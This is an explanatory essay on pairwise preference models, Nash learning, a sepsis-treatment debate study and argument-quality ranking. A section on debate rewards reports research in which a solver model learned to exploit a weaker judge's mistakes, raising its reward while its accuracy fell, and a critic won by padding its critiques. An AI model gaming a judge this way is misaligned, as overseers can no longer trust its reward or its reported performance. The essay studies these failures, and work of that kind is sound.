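The scores alone give log-odds of 0.74 for A over B, 0.74 for B over C and 1.49 for A over C. The cyclic part adds 0.64 to the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A, which restores the original figures. This judge has a cyclic part but no preference cycle, because the scores are far enough apart to preserve the order. In the 70% cycle, all the scores are zero and only the cyclic part remains. Bradley-Terry fitting recovers the transitive part only approximately. For the judge without a preference cycle, it gave 0.76 instead of 0.74, because it matches numbers of wins rather than log-odds.

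### Giving each pair its own score

To represent cycles, a model must score pairs of items instead of single items. The score must be skew-symmetric, meaning that the score of A against B is minus the score of B against A. The logistic function turns it into a probability as before. The most direct approach is a network that reads two responses together and predicts which wins. It can learn any pattern, but comparing 8 responses with one another means reading 28 pairs, and comparing 64 means reading 2,016. Its prediction may also depend on which response comes first.

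The general preference model avoids this cost. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, train a network that reads each response once and represents it by a list of numbers. In the simplest version there are two numbers, x and y, and the score of A against B is

s(A, B) = x_A × y_B − y_A × x_B

Swapping A and B changes the sign of the score, as it should. If every response has y = 1, the score is x_A − x_B, as in the Bradley-Terry model.

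We can think of each response as a point on a circle of radius 1 around the origin. The score of A against B is then the sine of the angle from A anticlockwise to B, so A beats every response less than half a turn ahead of it. If A, B and C are at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, each beats the next with a score of 0.87, which is a probability of 70%. Three points on a circle are therefore enough to produce the 70% cycle that the Bradley-Terry model cannot represent. Zhang and colleagues use several circles and add up the scores, weighting each circle according to the prompt.

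The researchers used GPT-4's ratings of qualities such as honesty and helpfulness to build cyclic sets of comparisons, then tested both models on them. The general preference model predicted 100% of the comparisons correctly, and the Bradley-Terry model predicted 50% to 63%. A ranking can get at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle right, so the Bradley-Terry model was close to its limit on some sets. Because the researchers constructed the cycles, the test shows that the general preference model can learn them, but not whether ordinary data contain enough of them to matter.

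Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that the model can't always represent a response that beats every member of a cycle. With one circle, no fourth response can beat all of A, B and C, because the three would have to lie within the half-turn ahead of it, and three points that form a cycle never fit into half a circle. With more circles, a fourth response can beat all three, but Huang and colleagues prove that for any fixed number of circles, there is some cycle for which the model can't represent such a response. This limitation is awkward because a response that is better than several mediocre ones is not unusual.

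Their solution is to add an ordinary score to the cyclic one:

s(A, B) = u_A − u_B + cyclic score of A against B

The cyclic score has a maximum, so a response with a high enough u beats every response in the cycle. The formula resembles the split into a transitive and a cyclic part, but it separates them fully only if the points average to the centre of the circle. In a trained model, Huang and colleagues found an average of about (0.13, −0.51), so the cyclic part contained some of the ranking.

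Gains on ordinary test data are modest and depend on the size of the network. On RewardBench, which tests how well reward models predict the better response, Zhang and colleagues report that scores rose from 74.9% to 82.3% for a model with 2 billion parameters, but only from 90.6% to 91.9% for one with 8 billion. On the harder RewardBench 2, Huang and colleagues found that the 8-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry and general preference models scored almost the same, 70.10% and 70.08%, while the combined model scored 70.95%.

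### Choosing a mixture that no rival beats

Replacing the reward model also changes the goal of training. With a single score per response, training maximizes the policy's average score. In a cycle every response loses to another, so there may be no best response. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) proposes looking for a policy that wins at least half its comparisons, on average, against every other policy. Two players who both use such a policy are at a Nash equilibrium of the game in which each submits a response and the judge picks the winner.

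In the 70% cycle, the equilibrium policy gives A, B and C a third of the time each. Against a rival that always gives A, this policy ties when it gives A, wins 30% of the time when it gives B and wins 70% of the time when it gives C, for an average of 50%. When some preferences in a cycle are stronger than others, the mixture is uneven. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and C beats A 60% of the time. If each pair meets equally often, A has the most wins and therefore the highest Bradley-Terry score, so a policy that maximises the score always gives A. The equilibrium policy gives C two thirds of the time and A and B one sixth each, because a policy that always gave A would lose to C 60% of the time.

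A mixture also changes more gradually when the population of judges changes slightly. Munos and colleagues describe three groups of people, almost equal in size, whose combined preferences form a two-thirds cycle. Reward-based training produces a policy that always gives one response if a particular group is slightly smaller than the others, and always gives a different response if that group is slightly larger. The equilibrium gives each response about a third of the time and shifts gradually as the group sizes change. Liu and colleagues prove that, with no ties and no penalty for moving away from the starting policy, Nash learning mixes responses exactly when no single response is preferred by a majority over every other. If there is a response that a majority prefers over every other, the policy always gives it.

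Even without cycles, Nash learning and reward-based training can disagree, because Nash learning counts wins and reward-based training averages scores. If the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly, a policy whose responses score 1 80% of the time and −10 the rest of the time wins about 58% of comparisons with a policy whose responses always score 0, but its average score is −1.2. Someone who cares how bad the failures are may well prefer the policy that always scores 0, even though it loses more often.

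Munos and colleagues find the equilibrium by training the policy against a blend of itself and its starting point. At each step, the policy and the blend each generate a response. A preference model estimates the probability that the policy's response beats the blend's, and the reward is that probability minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. In a summarization experiment with a language model as judge, the versions with a modest share of the starting policy in the blend beat conventional reward-based training in 52% to 60% of comparisons. Munos and colleagues warn that the comparison isn't fair because the two methods relied on different learned models, and say they didn't intend to show that either is superior.

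The method requires more than maximising a score does, because it needs a preference model that compares responses and an opponent that keeps generating new ones. According to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), developers accept a harder optimisation problem to drop the Bradley-Terry assumption. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that most theoretical analyses assume preferences are known, while in practice developers learn them only through expensive comparisons.

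Recent improvements are hard to attribute to cycles. Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model for three rounds and measured how often GPT-4-Turbo, acting as judge, preferred its answers to a reference model's. With their own training method and the larger reward models, the general preference model raised this win rate from 38.6% to 41.5%. But the answers also became much longer, which judges tend to favour. After a correction for length, the win rate was 39.0%, slightly below the Bradley-Terry model's 40.4%.

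Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, report a much larger gain on the same benchmark, with a length-corrected win rate of 56.5% against 41.9% for reinforcement learning with a Bradley-Terry reward model. They use three circles and rescale the scores from each before adding them, so that the policy can't gain much by exploiting a single quality such as length. They also adjust the weights during training if one circle starts to dominate. Umer and colleagues attribute the gain to scoring several dimensions separately, which would be useful even if nobody's preferences were cyclic. The same general preference model had done no better than a Bradley-Terry one on length-corrected win rates under earlier training methods, so the gain probably didn't come from representing cycles.

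Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, independently rebuilt a practical version of Nash learning called Direct Nash Optimization. It raised the length-corrected win rate against GPT-4o from 31.7% to 45.3% for one model and from 6.8% to 18.4% for another. These are single runs, and GPT-4o wrote the model answers, rated the training responses and judged the final results, so the gains may partly reflect its bias toward its own style. To save effort, the annotator rates each response instead of comparing pairs, and the algorithm builds pairs from responses whose ratings are far enough apart. Because the pairs are ordered by numerical ratings, those from one round of ratings for a prompt can never form a cycle.

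## A judge that scores an action together with its evidence

Sukovic and Radanovic fit a Bradley-Terry judge that gives a real number to every pair of action and evidence, but their debate game uses only which of two numbers is higher. They study the treatment of sepsis, a severe infection that damages the organs. Clinicians must repeatedly decide how much intravenous fluid and vasopressor to give. The study represents a patient with 44 features, such as heart rate, age and oxygen saturation, updated every four hours. An action combines one of five fluid doses with one of five vasopressor doses, so there are 25 actions.

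A doctor who checks an AI system's choice of treatment may not be able to take in 44 features at once. Sukovic and Radanovic therefore want a policy whose choices a doctor can check from a few facts. The facts should reflect the patient's real condition, and further facts shouldn't easily overturn the conclusion.

### From a debate to a reward

Sukovic and Radanovic first train a baseline policy, which learns only from how patients fared. They then train what they call a justifiable policy, which also learns from debates. Each debate compares two actions, a and b, for one patient at one moment, where b is the baseline policy's choice. One agent argues for a and the other for b. They take turns revealing three features of the patient each, without repeating any. The agents can mislead the judge only by choosing what to reveal, because the judge always sees a feature's true value.

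The judge model then scores both actions on the same six features, e. The payoff to the agent arguing for a is

- +1 if J(a, e) > J(b, e)
- 0 if the scores are equal
- −1 if J(a, e) < J(b, e)

and the other agent gets the opposite. The debate reward for action a is 5 times the payoff that results when both agents play as well as possible. Both agents see every move and the game is finite, so best play always leads to the same payoff, as in noughts and crosses. Sukovic and Radanovic approximate best play with trained neural networks.

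The payoff depends only on which action scores higher on the same evidence, so an ordering of actions for fixed evidence is enough. A debate doesn't even require an ordering, because each pair of actions would still have a winner if the judge's preferences among three actions formed a cycle.

The payoff also discards information that an ordering contains. For a given patient, it sorts the other 24 actions only by whether they beat, tie with or lose to the baseline's choice, so an action that barely beats it gets the same reward as the best one.

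### A game with three features

A smaller game shows how the agents can find their best moves without any scores. Suppose the patient has only three features, x, y and z, and each agent reveals one. The agent for fluids (F) goes first and the agent for the vasopressor (V) replies. The judge's preferences are as follows.

| Features revealed | Judge prefers |
|---|---|
| x and y | F |
| y and z | F |
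| x and z | V |

If F's agent opens with x or z, V's agent replies with the other and wins. If F's agent opens with y, the judge prefers F whether V's agent adds x or z. F's agent therefore opens with y, and the payoff is +1. F would also win if V's agent went first, because F's agent could reveal y if V's agent had not.

Sukovic and Radanovic also tried using the difference J(a, e) − J(b, e) as the payoff, since it might give the agents a more informative signal. Suppose F leads by 2 points on the pair x and y and by 0.5 on y and z, but trails by 3 on x and z. Opening with y now guarantees F's agent 0.5, while either other opening leads to −3, so the agent still opens with y and F still wins. In general, an agent can guarantee a positive difference exactly when it can guarantee a win, so both payoffs produce the same winner under best play. The margins could still help agents learn, but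 in the experiment, agents trained on score differences did about as well as the others when unopposed and slightly worse against an adversary.

Even if the judge orders the actions for each evidence set, debates may not order them. Suppose the judge ranks three actions, from best to worst, as follows.

| Features revealed | Judge's ranking |
|---|---|
| x and y | A, B, C |
| y and z | B, C, A |
| x and z | C, A, B |

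In this small game, an action that wins on two of the three evidence sets wins the debate, whoever starts. Its two winning sets share a feature, and its agent can always make sure that feature is revealed. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each on two sets, so the debate results form a cycle. These are Condorcet's three rankings again, with evidence sets instead of raters. If the baseline policy picks B, A earns a reward of +5, but if it picks C, A earns −5. Whether an action counts as justified in a debate can therefore depend on the baseline. Training wouldn't reveal such a cycle, because it compares actions only with the baseline's choice.

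### Adding debate rewards to survival rewards

The payoff depends only on an order, but the policy adds up its rewards over a patient's stay and mixes them with rewards for survival, so their size matters. At each step, the reward is

(1 − λ) × environment reward + λ × debate reward

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. The environment reward is +15 at the end if the patient survives and −15 if the patient dies, with smaller rewards along the way.

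Turning a lost debate into a won one raises the debate reward from −5 to +5, a gain of 10. Preventing a death gains 30. At equal weights, turning three lost debates into won ones therefore counts as much as preventing one death, ignoring discounting and the smaller rewards. For other weights, the equivalent number of debates is 3(1 − λ)/λ.

| λ | Debates that count as much as one life |
|---|---|
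| 0.25 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 1 |
| 1 | Survival doesn't count |

A patient's record has 13 steps on average, and each step can have a debate. With λ = 0.75, winning one debate instead of losing it offsets the penalty for a death.

Discounting changes these figures only slightly. A reward loses 1% of its value for each step of delay, so survival twelve steps away keeps 89% of its value, and about 2.7 early debate wins would match it at equal weights. The smaller rewards include one for changes in lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. It is worth at most 2 points per step, less than half the value of a debate win.

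The judge's comparisons don't determine this exchange rate. Sukovic and Radanovic chose the factor of 5, and with a factor of 10, half as many debates would match a life. Adding any two rewards requires some such rate. The researchers advise choosing λ with special care, since they found that it trades performance against justifiability.

Clipping also affects the trade-off. To stabilise training, Sukovic and Radanovic clip the policy's estimates of total future reward at ±20 when using them as learning targets, and penalise estimates outside that range. At equal weights, a won debate adds 2.5 and survival adds 7.5. If the patient will survive and the policy will win its next five debates, the total is 20, so further wins can't raise the clipped estimate. If the policy will win eleven more debates, the total reaches 20 even if the patient dies, so the clipped estimates no longer distinguish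 death from survival. This is an extreme case, partly because a debate earns nothing when both actions are the same.

### What the judge learned

Sukovic and Radanovic built the comparisons for training their judge from the records of 18,585 patients in MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care stays, rather than asking doctors for them. They assumed that a judge would always prefer what the clinician did, so for every recorded step they paired the clinician's action with one drawn at random from the other 24 and labelled the clinician's as better. They then trained the judge on these pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, showing it six randomly chosen features each time.

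We can work out which scores fit such data best. Let p(a | e) be the share of patients with revealed features e to whom clinicians gave action a. A comparison of a with b arises in two ways. Either the clinician chose a and the random draw was b, which has probability p(a | e)/24, or the clinician chose b and the draw was a, which has probability p(b | e)/24. The share of these comparisons that a wins is therefore

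p(a | e) / (p(a | e) + p(b | e))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula, with the frequency of each action as its strength. The best-fitting scores are

J(a, e) = log p(a | e) + c(e)

where c(e) can be any number that depends only on the evidence. If clinicians gave a to 30% of such patients and b to 10%, the judge should prefer a 75% of the time, and a's score should be log 3, or about 1.1, higher.

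So if the judge model fits well, the action that wins a debate is the one clinicians chose more often for patients with the same six features. This is a reasonable substitute for a doctor's opinion, but it favors common treatments. An unusual treatment for an unusual patient can win only if the agent arguing for it reveals the features that make the patient unusual.

Sukovic and Radanovic built their data in a way that made them fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, so their study can't show whether doctors' own comparisons would fit it. The comparisons between a strong and a weak language model that Pukdee and colleagues analysed also fit perfectly because of how they were built.

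### Scores that the comparisons don't determine

The number c(e) is arbitrary because both actions in a comparison always come with the same evidence. Adding c(e) to both scores doesn't change their difference, so the training loss stays the same, and c(e) can be different for every evidence set. There are about 7 million ways to choose six features out of 44, and each choice gives many evidence sets because the features' values vary. The trained network has some value of c(e) for each evidence set, but the labels don't determine which one.

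This freedom doesn't affect the debate, but it does affect other things an agent might try to maximise.

| What the agent for a maximises | What it needs from the judge | Do the comparisons determine it? |
|---|---|---|
| +1, 0 or −1 | Which action ranks higher given e | Yes |
| J(a, e) − J(b, e) | The log-odds of preferring a to b given e | Yes, if the Bradley-Terry model holds |
| J(a, e) | How well e supports a, compared with other evidence | No |

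Sukovic and Radanovic compared their debaters with an isolated agent, which learns to argue for an action without an opponent. Their appendix describes two versions of this agent. The one in the main results picks three features to maximise the action's score from a separate judge trained on three features at a time. The other picks all six features to maximise J(a, e). Neither objective includes the score of a rival action, so the agent's choice between two evidence sets depends on c(e). Sukovic and Radanovic don't raise this problem, which is an inference from the form of the loss.

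Suppose clinicians gave V to 40% of patients and F to 50% when the evidence was e1, and V to 30% and F to 10% when it was e2. If the network happened to learn c(e) = 0 for both, J(V, e1) would be −0.92 and J(V, e2) would be −1.20. An isolated agent arguing for V would then present e1, even though the judge scores F above V on e1 and V above F on e2. Adding 1 to both actions' scores on e2 would make the agent switch to e2 without changing any prediction about the judge's comparisons.

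In practice the problem seems to have been mild. The isolated agent, when nobody opposed it, persuaded the judge about as often as the debaters did. If c(e) had varied widely and at random, the agent would have sought evidence with high c(e) and done little better than random evidence.

### Evidence from language models

Reward models for text have the same freedom, with the prompt in place of the evidence. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested whether the part of the scores that the Bradley-Terry loss leaves free is still useful. They took 378 prompts with four responses each, which people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. They kept the 30% of responses with the highest reward-model scores across all prompts, then repeated the selection after subtracting from each score the model's average score for other, newly generated responses to the same prompt. The subtraction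 doesn't change the order of the responses to any one prompt.

Selecting responses by their original scores gave an average rating of 3.20 to 3.33, against 2.83 for random selection. Subtracting the averages from the scores lowered this rating for all six main reward models. The three models trained on pairwise preferences lost 0.15 to 0.33 points, while the three trained on ratings lost 0.07 to 0.15. So the pairwise models had learned something useful about which prompts had better responses, even though comparing responses to the same prompt doesn't require this. They presumably learned it because of how networks generalise.

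But much of the variation between prompts had nothing to do with quality. On a second dataset, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found almost no difference between prompts in people's ratings, yet 34% to 64% of the variation in the models' scores was between prompts. They then trained models with an extra loss term that pulled each prompt's average score towards its average human rating. With this term, the larger of two models selected responses that were rated 0.12 points higher than those selected without it. The model trained without the term was slightly better at ordering responses to the same prompt, with 76.1% of pairs correct compared with 75.3%.

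These results make it plausible that the sepsis judge's scores are partly comparable across evidence sets. But they are weak evidence, because the judge is a small network that takes 44 features as input and was not trained on a language model's training data.

A more direct solution is to ask for comparisons across evidence sets. Sun and colleagues point out that the Bradley-Terry model does not require both responses to answer the same prompt. They argue that pairs from different prompts should on average have larger score differences, which makes the annotations more reliable. For the sepsis judge, comparing treatments on different facts would determine the differences in c(e) between any evidence sets connected by a chain of such comparisons. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), which presents a method for learning preference strength, the same restriction applies to networks, whose scores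 are meaningfully comparable only between items or features connected by similar training comparisons.

The isolated agent could also avoid the problem by maximising J(a, e) − J(b, e), since c(e) cancels.

### How well the agents persuaded the judge

Sukovic and Radanovic tested how often the judge picked the clinician's action over the random alternative when the evidence came from different sources.

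| Source of the evidence | Judge picks the clinician's action |
|---|---|
| Six random features | 65% |
| Six features that SHAP rates most important | About 70% |
| Trained agent, with no opponent | Nearly 90% |
| Isolated agent, then an adversary | 38% |
| Debate-trained agent, alternating with an adversary | About 85% |

SHAP is a standard method for estimating how much each input contributed to a model's output. Here it selected the features that contributed most to the treatment policy's decision, which are not necessarily the ones that would convince a judge.

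The agent always argued for the clinician's action and nobody replied, so the nearly 90% figure measures persuasion and doesn't show whether the judge could resist a skilled agent arguing for the wrong action. Sukovic and Radanovic tested that better by training a separate adversary against each finished agent to win the judge over to the random alternative. Against the isolated agent, the adversary got the judge to pick the clinician's action less than half the time. Against the debate-trained agents, the judge still picked it about 85% of the time, well above the 65% for random features.

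Sukovic and Radanovic attribute the isolated agent's failure to evidence that is easy to refute. But unlike the debaters, the isolated agent trained without an opponent and maximised a raw score instead of a win. The missing opponent is the likelier cause, since the agent did well when unopposed. Training an isolated agent on the difference between the two actions' scores would have separated the two explanations. The isolated agent also had to reveal all its features before the adversary replied, but that doesn't seem to explain its failure, because the version that took turns with its adversary did worse.

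With four features, the judge's accuracy fell to about 59% on random evidence but was still almost 90% when unopposed agents chose the evidence, so four well-chosen features were apparently nearly as persuasive as six.

### How well the policies treated patients

Sukovic and Radanovic couldn't try their policies on patients, so they estimated the results from past records. They used weighted importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose recorded treatment resembles what the policy would have done. By this estimate, policies trained partly on debates performed nearly as well as the baseline policy. When a debate-trained policy and the baseline chose different actions, the judge mostly preferred the debate-trained policy's choice. The debate-trained policies also differed from the baseline more often as λ rose. The judge rated the two actions equal in 49% of cases at λ = 0.25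 and in 35% at λ = 1.

To see what the judge loses by seeing only six features, they trained another judge on all 44 and used its preferences as the reward. The resulting policies agreed with the clinicians' choices about as often as the debate-trained ones, but their estimated performance was better, by a margin that seemed to grow with λ. Debate thus recovered most of the useful information from 14% of the features.

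The policy with λ = 1 was still competitive even though its reward doesn't include survival, which Sukovic and Radanovic find encouraging. But this policy learned from the same hospital records, so the action at each step was the clinician's. The debate reward for a step was high when the judge preferred the clinician's action to the baseline's, and the judge had learned to prefer whatever clinicians did. A policy trained on such rewards should come close to imitating clinicians, and imitating competent clinicians is likely to give decent results whether or not debate works.

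### What synthetic preferences leave untested

In these data, the preferred action never depends on the evidence. If the clinician gave a vasopressor to the patient with low blood pressure and fluid in the lungs, the vasopressor is labeled as better even when the six random features include nothing about the lungs. A doctor who saw only the blood pressure might well prefer fluids. The experiments therefore don't test whether people can judge a treatment from a few selected facts. Sukovic and Radanovic suggest studying this in future research.

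Real doctors would also disagree, change their minds and call some treatments equally good, while these labels always have a winner. Sukovic and Radanovic mention belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument as strong because its conclusion seems plausible, which gets worse under time pressure. A judge with a strong belief bias would prefer the same treatment whatever the agents revealed, so debate would be pointless.

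The random alternatives may have made the comparisons too easy. A random dose is probably far from the one the clinician gave, and a doctor would more often have to choose between neighbouring doses. Sukovic and Radanovic tested this by using alternatives that changed each dose by at most one level. The judge's accuracy fell because the comparisons were harder, but they report that the resulting judge was about as capable.

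Treating the clinician as always right prevents the judge from favouring a better treatment over the usual one. In training, only the survival rewards can favour an improvement on clinicians' practice, and a higher λ gives them less weight.

### Debate rewards for language models

Later experiments with debate as a training signal use language models as judges, without a Bradley-Terry score. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class both as a solver of mathematics problems and as a critic of the solutions. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads the solution and the criticism and votes eight times on whether the answer is correct. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's is the rest. If six votes favour the solver, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.

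Under the sepsis study's payoff, votes of five to three and eight to nothing would both count as a win. The vote share distinguishes them without assuming that scores exist, because it estimates the judge's probability directly. It also stays between 0 and 1, so a unanimous verdict can't produce an infinite reward. Because the judge decides whether one answer is correct, instead of which of two actions is better, its votes mean the same thing on every problem. There is therefore no arbitrary c(e), although the judge may still be more lenient on some problems than on others.

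Kenton and colleagues compared this with training in which the judge saw only the solution. Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when a program checked the answers.

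A critic helps only under certain conditions. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports gains for three of five pairs of debater and judge. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims rather than repeating them. The sepsis judge has no claims to check, because the agents can reveal only true measurements.

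The rules of the debate also affect who wins. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate because the judge favoured long answers. So they limited critiques to 150 words, which kept the critic from fully explaining some objections. Sukovic and Radanovic avoided that kind of imbalance by letting each agent reveal the same number of features.

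## Ranking arguments by scores or by order

The sepsis judge scores a treatment together with a few facts about one patient. Persuasion researchers compare arguments on their own merits by asking which of two texts makes the better case. Some turn the answers into scores with the Bradley-Terry model or a related one. Logicians have built methods that need only the order of two conflicting arguments, and others that don't need an order at all.

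### Which argument is more convincing?

Habernal and Gurevych (2016) collected 1,052 arguments from two debate websites for *Which argument is more convincing?* The arguments covered 32 topics, each one side of a debate, such as the case for compulsory physical education in schools. Within each topic, the researchers paired every argument with every other, for a total of 16,927 pairs, and paid five people on Mechanical Turk to judge each pair. The judges could call two arguments equally convincing, and had to explain their choice in writing. Many said that the winner cited facts or examples, or that the loser strayed from the question.

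Habernal and Gurevych then asked whether these judgments form a ranking. For each topic they discarded the 5% of pairs with the least reliable answers. They added the rest to a diagram one at a time, each as an arrow from winner to loser, and left out any pair that would have completed a cycle. The table gives the average number of pairs they left out per topic.

| Order of adding pairs | Without ties (400 pairs) | With ties (503 pairs) |
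|---|---|---|
| Most reliable first | 35 | 132 |
| Random | 42 | 162 |
| Least reliable first | 60 | 208 |

Between 9% and 15% of the clear preferences conflicted with the others, and reliable answers conflicted less. These figures count conflicting pairs, not cycles, because one conflicting pair can complete many cycles. They don't show that any one person had cyclic preferences, because different people judged different pairs.

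Ties made the problem much worse. Habernal and Gurevych merged equally convincing arguments into one point, so if A tied with B and B with C, they had to discard any preference between A and C. They conclude that people find it harder to judge equality consistently. But Luce's coffee drinker would cause the same problem without making a mistake, because her ties aren't transitive.

Habernal and Gurevych treat convincingness as a strict ranking once ties are removed, and they released a dataset without the pairs that violate this ranking. Because this filtering removed any cycles, the dataset can't be evidence that convincingness is transitive.

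### Why fit scores at all?

Simpson and Gurevych (2018), in *Finding Convincing Arguments Using Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning*, decided against modelling only the ordering of arguments. Ten arguments have 3.6 million possible orderings, so this approach usually takes a lot of computation, and an ordering can't show how far apart two arguments at similar ranks are. They used Thurstone's model instead, with a function that predicts an argument's convincingness from its text. It beat earlier methods, especially with little or unreliable data. However, the two tasks, ranking the arguments and picking the winner of each pair, need only an ordering, and the scores were a convenient way to get one.

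Scores can also allow for differences between judges. Simpson and Gurevych (2019), in *Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning for Crowds*, found that modelling each person's preferences improved predictions of the consensus, and that modelling the consensus improved predictions of personal preferences.

### A scale from a third of the pairs

Comparing every pair of arguments takes many judgments. *Efficient Pairwise Annotation of Argument Quality* (Gienapp, Stein and colleagues, 2020) reduces the number by arranging the arguments on a topic in a ring of groups. Judges compare each argument with the others in its own group and with all those in the two neighbouring groups. With 64 arguments in eight groups of eight, they compare each argument with 7 from its own group and 16 from the neighbouring groups, which makes 736 comparisons instead of 2,016. Every argument gets the same number of comparisons,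 and the comparisons link all the arguments directly or indirectly.

Arguments on opposite sides of the ring are never compared directly, so the model estimates their order from chains of other comparisons. The reduction in comparisons therefore relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption that odds multiply along a chain.

Gienapp and colleagues tested the method on Habernal and Gurevych's data, where every pair had five judgments. Scores fitted to 14% of the judgments correlated at 0.92 with scores fitted to all of them, and with 7% the correlation was 0.82. For a fixed number of judgments, comparing new pairs worked slightly better than asking several people about the same pair. But the benchmark scores came from the same model fitted to all the judgments, so the test can't detect errors that come from the model itself.

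They then built a new dataset of 1,271 arguments on 20 topics. In separate rounds, judges chose which text had the better logical structure, which had the better style, and which would be more useful in a debate. They fitted the scores with Rao and Kupper's model of ties, and kept them finite by adding an invented argument with one win and one loss against every real one. The whole dataset cost about $800.

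The three sets of scores correlated at between 0.55 and 0.63, and a single underlying factor accounted for 73% of their variation. Gienapp and colleagues therefore combined them into one score for overall quality. They treated the three scores as coordinates, shifted them all to be positive, and took the distance from zero. This distance depends on the size of the scores and on the shift. For example, with two coordinates, an argument at (5, 0) is 5 from zero and one at (3.2, 3.2) is 4.5 from zero. If we add 2 to every score, the distances become 7.28 and 7.35, and the order reverses. The zero point is arbitrary, so the order can reverse without any change in the judges' answers.

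Grades may be enough to order two arguments when the grades are far apart. *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019) reports a study in which people both graded arguments individually and compared 14,000 pairs, and the comparisons agreed with the grades in such cases. The paper suggests saving the more expensive comparisons for arguments with similar grades.

### Language models as judges of arguments

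Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, had 12 open-weight language models judge the same 1,271 arguments. For each of the three questions, each model judged the 13,952 pairs that people had compared, answering A, B or tie. The researchers ran each comparison three times, kept the majority answer, and fitted Bradley-Terry scores, treating a tie as one win for each side.

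The best model, Llama-70B with a few worked examples in its prompt, agreed with the human judge on 52.9% of pairs. Random answers agreed on 35.8%, and always answering A agreed on about 47%. The model therefore did only about six percentage points better than a judge who never reads the arguments.

Ocampo and colleagues call the agreement moderate because Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.493. But random answers should have a kappa close to 0, and in this study they scored 0.286. If chance agreement is the 35.8% from random guessing, the usual formula gives a kappa of about 0.27 for the best model.

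The fitted scores separate the models from the baselines more clearly. Llama-70B's scores had a rank correlation of 0.477 with the human scores, against 0.121 for always answering A. The Kendall correlation was 0.327, which means the two rankings put roughly two in three pairs of arguments in the same order. Each argument appears in about 22 comparisons, so many errors cancel out. A bias towards one position doesn't help, because it carries almost no information about the arguments. Mistral-22B, which often answered B, agreed with people on about 43% of pairs, but its scores had a slightly negative correlation with theirs.

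Only one person judged each pair, so nobody knows how often two people would have agreed. A model may not be able to do much better than 53%, though newer models may do better than these.

### Ranking debaters by wins and by readers

*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) fits two sets of Bradley-Terry scores to debaters instead of arguments. Thirteen computer science undergraduates and nine language-model systems held 192 debates about government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare. The systems were GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium, each set up as a single agent, as a team of agents, and as a team that could look up material. A debater lost by conceding the opponent's opening claim or withdrawing their own. A debate with no loser after 40 turns, or after 30 minutes if a human took part, was a draw. The researchers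 call the ranking from these results logical persuasiveness.

A ranking of subjective persuasiveness is based on 1,386 comparisons of excerpts from the debates. For each comparison, seven people read excerpts from two speakers on the same political side and chose the more persuasive speaker.

The nine language-model systems took the top nine places in the readers' ranking. In the ranking from debate results, a student came first and five of the top ten were students. Readers ranked that student 15th, and their top-ranked system came 13th on debate results. The two rankings put 38% of all pairs of debaters in opposite orders, and unrelated rankings would do so for about 50%.

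Robinson and colleagues conclude that sounding persuasive and arguing well are different abilities, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Each language model judged whether it had lost its own debates, so a model that refused to concede would have scored well however badly it argued. The students took part in only 48 of the debates, fewer than five each on average, so their scores from debate results are very uncertain. The researchers report no confidence intervals, and some of the disagreement is probably due to chance.

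The readers' ranking is based on far more data, 882 judgments per debater. Readers often disagreed about individual pairs, but the overall ranking was nearly the same for men and women, and for people on the left and right. So fitted scores can be stable even when judges often disagree.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) also found that models can win debates more often on the side where their arguments are rated worse. The study first established which side four language models took on 145 moral and other contested questions. The models then debated each other, with a weaker model as judge, and won more often when they defended the side they had taken. But when GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, it rated those against the model's own side as better, especially for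 clarity and relevance. The debate judge also favoured whoever spoke second when the debaters took turns, which a single score per debater can't represent.

The same judge can rank two systems differently depending on whether it compares their outputs or grades each one separately. Hu (2026) used GPT-5.4 to evaluate ARGUS, a system that writes persuasive articles, both in pairs and one article at a time. On one set of topics, ARGUS had an Elo rating of 1804, against 1509 for a simpler method, but its average grade for persuasiveness was marginally lower, at 4.19 against 4.21 out of 5.

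A Bradley-Terry fit always places the items on one scale, so the scale is not evidence that argument strength is a single quantity. An overall score is reasonable for Gienapp and colleagues' dataset because its three questions have a lot in common, but winning a debate and impressing a reader seem to have less in common.

### Multiplying strengths up a tree

Checking a claim requires combining arguments as well as ranking them. In *ART* (Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes arguments for and against a claim, and optionally arguments for and against each of those, forming a tree with the claim at the top. A judge model then works through four steps.

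1. It compares each supporting argument with each attacking one and picks the more persuasive.
2. A Bradley-Terry fit turns the wins into strengths, which the system rescales to add up to 1.
3. The judge also rates each argument alone from 0 to 1, and the system averages this rating with the fitted strength.
4. The system combines the strengths, s, of the arguments on each side by multiplication. It calculates

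gap = product of (1 − s) over the supporting arguments − product of (1 − s) over the attacking arguments

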